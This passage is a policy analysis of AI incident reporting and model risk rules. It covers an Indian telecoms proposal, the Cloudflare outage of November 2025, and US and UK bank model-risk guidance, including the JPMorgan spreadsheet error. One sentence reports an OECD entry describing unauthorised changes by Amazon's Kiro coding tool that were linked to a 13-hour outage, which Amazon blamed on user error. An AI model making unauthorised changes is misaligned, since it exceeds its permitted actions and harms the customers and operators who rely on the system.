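*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examines whether this gap exists in India, which has no general AI law. Agarwal works for India's Department of Telecommunications. India's telecoms rules require companies to report security incidents within six hours. A separate law covers breaches of personal data, and general cybersecurity rules cover a wide range of "cyber incidents".

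Agarwal and Nene concluded that a complete network outage caused by AI would count as a cyber incident. But the rules would probably not cover a model that gives some customers slower service, or one that gradually goes out of date. In both cases the network keeps running, nobody has broken into it, and no personal data has leaked.

A proposed new category, the telecommunications AI incident, would include disrupted or degraded service, misuse of network resources or data, and harm to people, property or the environment, whether or not anyone intended the result. Examples include a program that restarts equipment at the busiest time of day and a maintenance model that fails to detect faulty hardware.

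These are examples of what could go wrong, and Agarwal and Nene acknowledge that data on actual AI failures in Indian telecoms are scarce. The scarcity doesn't refute their argument, since companies have had no duty to collect such data, but it makes it hard to estimate how many reports a new duty would produce.

The proposed definition also includes "bias, vulnerabilities, or unpredictable outcomes in automated processes". Read literally, this could cover a model that predicted one evening's demand badly, even if no customers were affected. Agarwal and Nene would make reporting compulsory only for high-risk incidents, so what had to be reported would depend largely on how the regulator defined "high-risk".

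The eight recommendations include having an existing technical body collect incident reports and develop standard categories for them, and adding criteria for AI to the tests for telecoms equipment. Companies that report in good faith could get protection from liability, which may be important because they fear for their reputation and may not know why a complex model failed.

### Testing the definitions on the Cloudflare outage

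The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 is a useful test case because the system that failed included a machine-learning model, but ordinary software faults caused the failure.

| Database or rule | Does the outage fit? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Arguably, since an AI system was "implicated" | No title added from November 2025 to July 2026 mentions it |
| OECD monitor | Yes, if the AI system includes the software around the model and the network is critical infrastructure | No known entry |
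| AI Act, Article 73 | No, the model is not high-risk | No duty to report, even once Article 73 has full effect |
| EU network-security rules | Very probably, because of the length and scale of the outage | Reportable whatever the cause |
| EU financial-resilience rules | Only for a financial firm whose own services were badly affected | Depends on the firm |
| Agarwal and Nene's definition | Yes, if the network counts as a telecoms service | None, because it is only a proposal |

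The result for the AI Incident Database is based on the titles of 365 entries in Atherton's three roundups, the first of which covers November 2025 to January 2026. Editors could have added the outage later. The OECD result is less certain because the monitor is very large and its titles vary widely, so a search could easily miss an entry.

The outage would also fall outside Article 73 because the disruption, though serious, was not irreversible. Cloudflare restored most traffic in about three hours. The OECD's definition does not require irreversibility. If a ChatGPT outage with some 250 complaints disrupted critical infrastructure, an outage that stopped most of Cloudflare's core traffic surely did too. The British government, however, knew of no such disruption in the UK.

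Journalists' choice of words can't fully explain why the outage is missing. TechInformed reported the next day that Cloudflare's system "uses an AI model" to score requests. Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack* also mentioned the machine-learning model, but attributed the outage to a change to database permissions. Readers of either article had enough information to submit the outage, but may have decided that AI was not to blame.

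A smaller outage supports this explanation. In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs failed for 13 hours in mainland China. Both databases include the outage because press reports linked it to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) describes unauthorised changes by Kiro, while Amazon blamed user error. The Cloudflare outage affected far more people, but nobody suspected the model of doing anything wrong.

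Leaving out the Cloudflare outage makes sense if a database is meant only to collect examples of AI behaving badly, but less sense if it is also meant to show which services depend on AI and how that dependence can cause them to fail. Two outages are too few to establish how editors and language models usually decide what to record, but they show that a disruption can be large and still go unrecorded.

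### One more question on the outage form

A regulator could make a smaller change than Agarwal and Nene propose by adding a question about learned components to the outage forms that companies already complete. The regulator would then learn about failures like Cloudflare's even if no journalist mentioned AI, and companies would not have to report any more events.

If the form asked only whether AI was "involved", Cloudflare could reasonably have answered yes or no. It would work better to ask whether the failed system contained a learned component, and whether that component's output contributed to the failure. Cloudflare would have answered yes to the first question and no to the second.

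Cloudflare could answer quickly because it built the system itself. A company that uses bought software might have to ask its supplier, who may be slow or unwilling to answer. The form should therefore accept "don't know". If many companies gave that answer, the regulator would learn that they don't know what their own systems contain.

Companies may also guess at the cause of a failure if they have to report it too early. For about two hours, Cloudflare's engineers thought they might be under attack. In a more complicated failure, the cause could still be unclear when India's six-hour reporting deadline expired. A regulator could avoid much of the guesswork by asking for the cause only in a final report, after the company has investigated.

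The risk of inflated counts is harder to remove. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 outage reports a year, and a learned component contributed to 50 of the outages. Companies correctly identify 40 of these, but also mistakenly attribute 5% of the other 950, or about 48, to a learned component. The regulator would count 88 AI-related outages, more than half of them wrongly. It should therefore check a sample of the reports before publishing a total, and report separately how many failed systems merely contained a learned component.

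The question also wouldn't reveal harms that are too small or slow to count as an outage. A model that gives one district slightly worse service for a year would never lead to an outage report. Agarwal and Nene's broader duty could cover it, but someone at the company would first have to notice the difference and connect it to the model.

The question is still worth trying, because these outages already have to be reported and answering it would add little work. A regulator could first test the wording by having two engineers separately answer the question for the same 100 past outage reports. If they often disagreed, the question would not be ready for a national form.

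## Bank rules that cover every model, whether or not it is called AI

A regulator learns about a system from an outage form only after the system has failed. Bank supervisors start earlier, and for years have expected banks to know which models they run and to have someone check each one, whether it is a neural network or an old textbook formula. Banks call this work model risk management.

The best-known statement of the approach is SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued it in April 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. US regulators replaced it in April 2026 with a shorter and much milder text.

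### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into numerical estimates. Logistic regressions and neural networks that score loan applicants both fit this definition. A lender therefore couldn't avoid the guidance by choosing the older technique, logistic regression, though it might be able to avoid the EU's AI Act that way.

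The definition still depends partly on technique. A list of blocked accounts isn't a model because it doesn't estimate anything. A chatbot that writes letters to customers arguably isn't one either, because it produces text instead of numerical estimates.

The two agencies saw two main dangers. A model can be wrong, or a bank can use a good model for the wrong purpose, such as applying a score built for car loans to mortgages. Their remedy was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have no reason to protect it and are senior enough to get it changed.

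Banks were also expected to keep a firm-wide inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. Internal auditors had to check that the inventory was accurate and complete. California's count of high-risk systems had no such check.

### A fraud score from inventory to retirement

Suppose a bank trains a model to give every card payment a fraud score from 0 to 100, and staff phone the customer when the score reaches 90. Under the 2011 guidance, the bank adds the model to its inventory while still developing it. The entry describes the model's purpose, its data, the people responsible, any limits on its use, and the dates of past and planned checks. One limit might be that staff can't use the score for bank transfers, because nobody has tested the model on transfers.

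Someone who did not build the model and has no stake in it validates it before it goes into use. The validator examines the reasons for the design and checks that the training data resemble the bank's own customers. She changes the inputs slightly to see whether the scores jump, tries extreme values, and compares the results with those of another model. She also checks that the software does what the documents describe. A similar check could have revealed the swapped formulas in OxRec, the Dutch probation service's tool.

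Once the model is running, the bank compares its scores with what happened. Suppose the bank expects the model to flag at least 80% of fraudulent payments. In January the model flags 85%, but thieves then switch to smaller purchases, and the share falls by two percentage points a month, reaching 79% in April. Because customers can take weeks to report fraud, the bank may not know the model has fallen below 80% until May or June. A bank that relied on a yearly review in December would not find out until then.

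This comparison catches ageing, in which the model stays the same while the world changes. A silent change, such as a supplier starting to send payment amounts in pence instead of pounds, needs a different check. A £20 purchase would then reach the model as 2,000, and thousands of ordinary payments would score above 90. Nobody would have edited the model, just as nobody had edited Cloudflare's before its feature file doubled in size. The guidance covers such faults under "process verification", which includes regular checks that incoming data are still accurate and complete. A daily check of the average payment would catch this error.

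| What changes | Check most likely to catch it | How the bank could still miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves change their tactics | Comparing scores with confirmed fraud | Customers report the fraud late |
| A supplier changes the data | Checks on incoming data | The checks look only for missing values |
| A programmer edits the code | A log of changes, and a new test | Someone decides the edit is too small to test |
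| The bank retrains the model every week | Comparing old and new versions | Each week's change is small |
| Staff use the score for transfers | Comparing actual use with permitted use | Nobody tells the model's owner |

If staff often overrule a model's score, or their own decisions turn out better, the guidance also treats this as a sign that the model needs work. If a bank's staff had disagreed with a tool as often as Dutch probation workers did with OxRec, a bank following the guidance would have had to find out why.

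At least once a year, the bank reviews whether the model still works and whether the earlier checks are still adequate. When the bank replaces the model, the old one stays in the inventory for a time, listed as recently retired. That gives someone a reason to confirm it has been removed, unlike Knight Capital's Power Peg, which was left in place.

### The 2026 replacement

The rules began to loosen in 2025, when the OCC clarified that small community banks did not have to validate their models every year. That October, a trade group for consumer banks asked the government to promote a more "innovation-centric" approach to managing model risk (CBA, 2025).

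On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaces it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's examiners' booklet on model risk management and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

The table compares the two American texts with the British one.

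| | US, 2011 | US, 2026 | UK, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Firms with approval to use their own models to calculate capital |
| Models | Quantitative methods that produce numerical estimates | Only "complex" ones | Quantitative methods, whether or not the output is a number |
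| Fixed rules | Not mentioned separately | Excluded if no statistical, economic or financial theory lies behind them | Firms should consider similar checks if the rules are complex and important |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Described as common practice | Firms should keep one |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model | Depends on the model's risk |

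The guidance still covers a fraud score based on a neural network at a bank with $50 billion in assets, but usually not at a bank with $20 billion, unless the smaller bank has an unusually large exposure to model risk. If the larger bank replaced the network with a fixed rule, such as blocking every foreign payment above $5,000, the guidance probably wouldn't cover that rule.

The biggest change is that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", according to the agencies. They can still act if poor management of models breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe. But an examiner who finds that nobody has validated the bank's fraud score can't object just because the guidance recommends validation. She has to show that the omission is unsafe, which is hard to do before the model fails.

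There is a reasonable case for some of this, because models differ greatly in the damage they can do. A validator who no longer has to review a forecast of branch visitors every year has more time to review the fraud score. The agencies also still suggest that banks identify their less important models and watch for signs that those models are becoming important. That advice is useful only if the bank keeps a broad inventory, which the agencies now encourage much less firmly.

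The exclusion of generative AI is harder to justify as a permanent arrangement. The agencies excluded it because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", and they also excluded AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as produce estimates. The European Commission suggested that long use could be a reason to leave a system out of the AI Act, whereas the American agencies kept the familiar models in and left the new ones out. The American approach is more sensible if the aim is to watch what people take for granted, but it leaves banks without specific guidance on the systems they understand least.

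Bankers disagree about how much regulators' silence on generative AI matters. In American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a commentator argues that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply. But American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to work out the controls on AI agents for themselves. The agencies had promised to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI but were still only planning to in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

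In September, the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, lists of documents and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework that mainly covers generative AI and agents. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" because an executive order had just renamed AI. The OCC (2026) tells examiners not to treat the technology as a separate category of risk, and says that a simple rule-based agent allowed to move money could be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in its summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), that the framework sets no requirements for banks.

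The change of name shows an advantage of the older approach. Neither the 2011 nor the 2026 definition of a model contains the term "artificial intelligence", so the fraud score still counts as a model whatever the government calls the technology.

### The British version

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, published its principles in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) applies them to models "regardless of technology". Its *PS6/23* (2023) narrowed the final policy to firms that have approval to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, but other banks may follow the principles if they wish.

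The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) resembles the 2011 American guidance but goes further in several places. Each firm must make a named senior manager responsible for model risk as a whole. OxRec had no such manager. Firms also sort models into tiers by importance and complexity, and check the top tiers more often and more thoroughly.

The British text also deals more directly than ESMA's briefing with small adjustments that add up. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to test for material changes "over a period of time" in models that recalibrate themselves and to compare the old and new outputs with actual outcomes.

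The authority's statement also addresses complex sets of fixed rules. If a bank replaced its fraud score with 400 hand-written rules, the result might not count as a model, but the bank should still consider applying the relevant checks. The authority had updated the statement by August 2026, so the current wording may differ.

### JPMorgan's spreadsheet

The most famous failure under the 2011 guidance began within a year of its publication at JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. The office lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts.

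The office used a model to estimate its "value at risk", the loss it should exceed on only about one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the estimate was above the office's limit. The bank then approved a new model, which cut the figure roughly in half. The new model used conventional statistics, with no machine learning, and ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand.

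In January 2013, a JPMorgan task force reported an error in a spreadsheet used for one of the bank's risk models. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, the spreadsheet gave 1 divided by 5, or 20%, instead of 1 divided by 2.5, or 40%. The error halved every movement measured this way, though the task force could not establish exactly how much it lowered the model's estimate of risk.

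The bank had the independent reviewers that the guidance called for, and they approved the model, accepting limited testing against past results and a promise to automate the spreadsheets later. The task force found signs that the reviewers had hurried because the office was over its limit. The guidance had specifically warned that spreadsheets were prone to error and that reviewers needed enough influence to resist the people who wanted a model approved.

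A correct figure might not have prevented the loss, because warnings from model risk management help only if managers act on them. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the office had exceeded its main risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and that managers had largely disregarded the breaches or raised the limits.

### How well the rules work

As with the market access rule, we can't tell from one failure how often the guidance succeeds. US examiners' findings are normally confidential, so outsiders can't count the banks with incomplete model inventories or overdue validations.

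The public evidence is mixed. KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023), a consultancy's account of the British rules, mentions poor-quality models submitted to the regulator and a general reluctance to fund model risk teams. KPMG sells advice on managing model risk, so it has an interest in describing the problem as serious, but the regulator did decide that banks needed firmer principles.

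McKinsey estimated in *The evolution of model risk management* (2017) that the number of models at large institutions was growing by 10 to 25% a year. At 15%, a bank with 1,000 models would have about 2,000 after five years. A team that could review 1,000 models a year would then get to each one only every two years, unless the bank hired more reviewers or let them skip minor models. Reviewing every model annually was therefore likely to become expensive or superficial.

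Models bought from suppliers are another weak point. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had built it. The 2011 guidance told banks to demand test results from suppliers, and to rely more on their own tests when a supplier kept its code secret. But a small bank may have little power to get those results, and its own tests can detect that a model fails without explaining why.

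### The argument from existing rules

If bank supervisors can oversee a fraud score without calling it AI, other regulators might be able to do the same for routine systems in their own industries. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this argument more generally in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to spread as each industry worked out how to use them. They argue that a system's safety depends heavily on where and how people use it. Competitive pressure to cut corners also differs between industries, so they favour rules written for each industry. They do not claim that every industry already has adequate rules, and they want governments to collect better evidence about how AI is used and how it fails.

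Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. This is convincing for the fraud score. A bank examiner knows what fraud costs, can compare the bank with its competitors and can ask to see the validation report. A new AI authority would have to learn all this, and might first have to decide whether logistic regression counts as AI.

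Most industries have no equivalent of a bank examiner. A bank needs a licence, and its supervisor can inspect its records even when nothing has gone wrong. No comparable supervisor routinely examines Amazon's demand forecasts, Google's route scores or Gmail's spam filter. The authorities with powers over these companies see only part of what they do. France's data protection authority, for example, examined Amazon's scanners but not its forecasts.

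Supporters of sector rules can answer that governments should create the missing supervisors instead of passing a general law that depends on a contested definition. That may well be better in the long run. But the argument from existing rules applies only where such rules exist, so legislators who want sector rules for warehouses or web filters would have to write them.

Existing rules can also become weaker, as the American change of 2026 shows. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The same month, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that banking regulators were doing more to contain AI risks. So supervisors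 grew more worried about AI after giving up some of their leverage over models.

### Copying the approach in logistics and web services

A government that wanted similar rules for warehouses or web filters would first have to decide whose losses count. The 2026 American guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and even the broader 2011 and British versions are mainly about harm to the bank. That focus works fairly well for fraud, because the bank often bears the loss, but it would work badly for a warehouse forecast that overloads workers or a navigation app that slows traffic on a street whose residents don't use the app. The rules would have to name those people and require companies to measure what happens to them.

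Measurement would also be harder for a company that runs a web filter. A bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent because customers complain about missing money, and a logistics company already has most of the records it needs. But a company seldom learns that its web filter has blocked a real person, who may simply go to another site. It would have to send test visits through the filter, or let a small random sample of suspicious visitors through and see what they do.

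Some steps could not be copied exactly, because Cloudflare was generating 288 feature files a day and no independent reviewer could validate each one. Reviewers could instead validate the program that produces the files and the automatic checks that each file must pass.

The company would also need reviewers with the authority to stop a release, and someone outside it would have to check that they used that authority. Labour inspectorates could do this for warehouses if they hired people who understand forecasting. The EU authorities that already receive reports of serious outages are the obvious candidates for content delivery networks. Both could begin with the largest firms, ask each for an inventory, and inspect a few of the models listed. They should also pick a few systems they know the company uses and check whether the inventory includes them.
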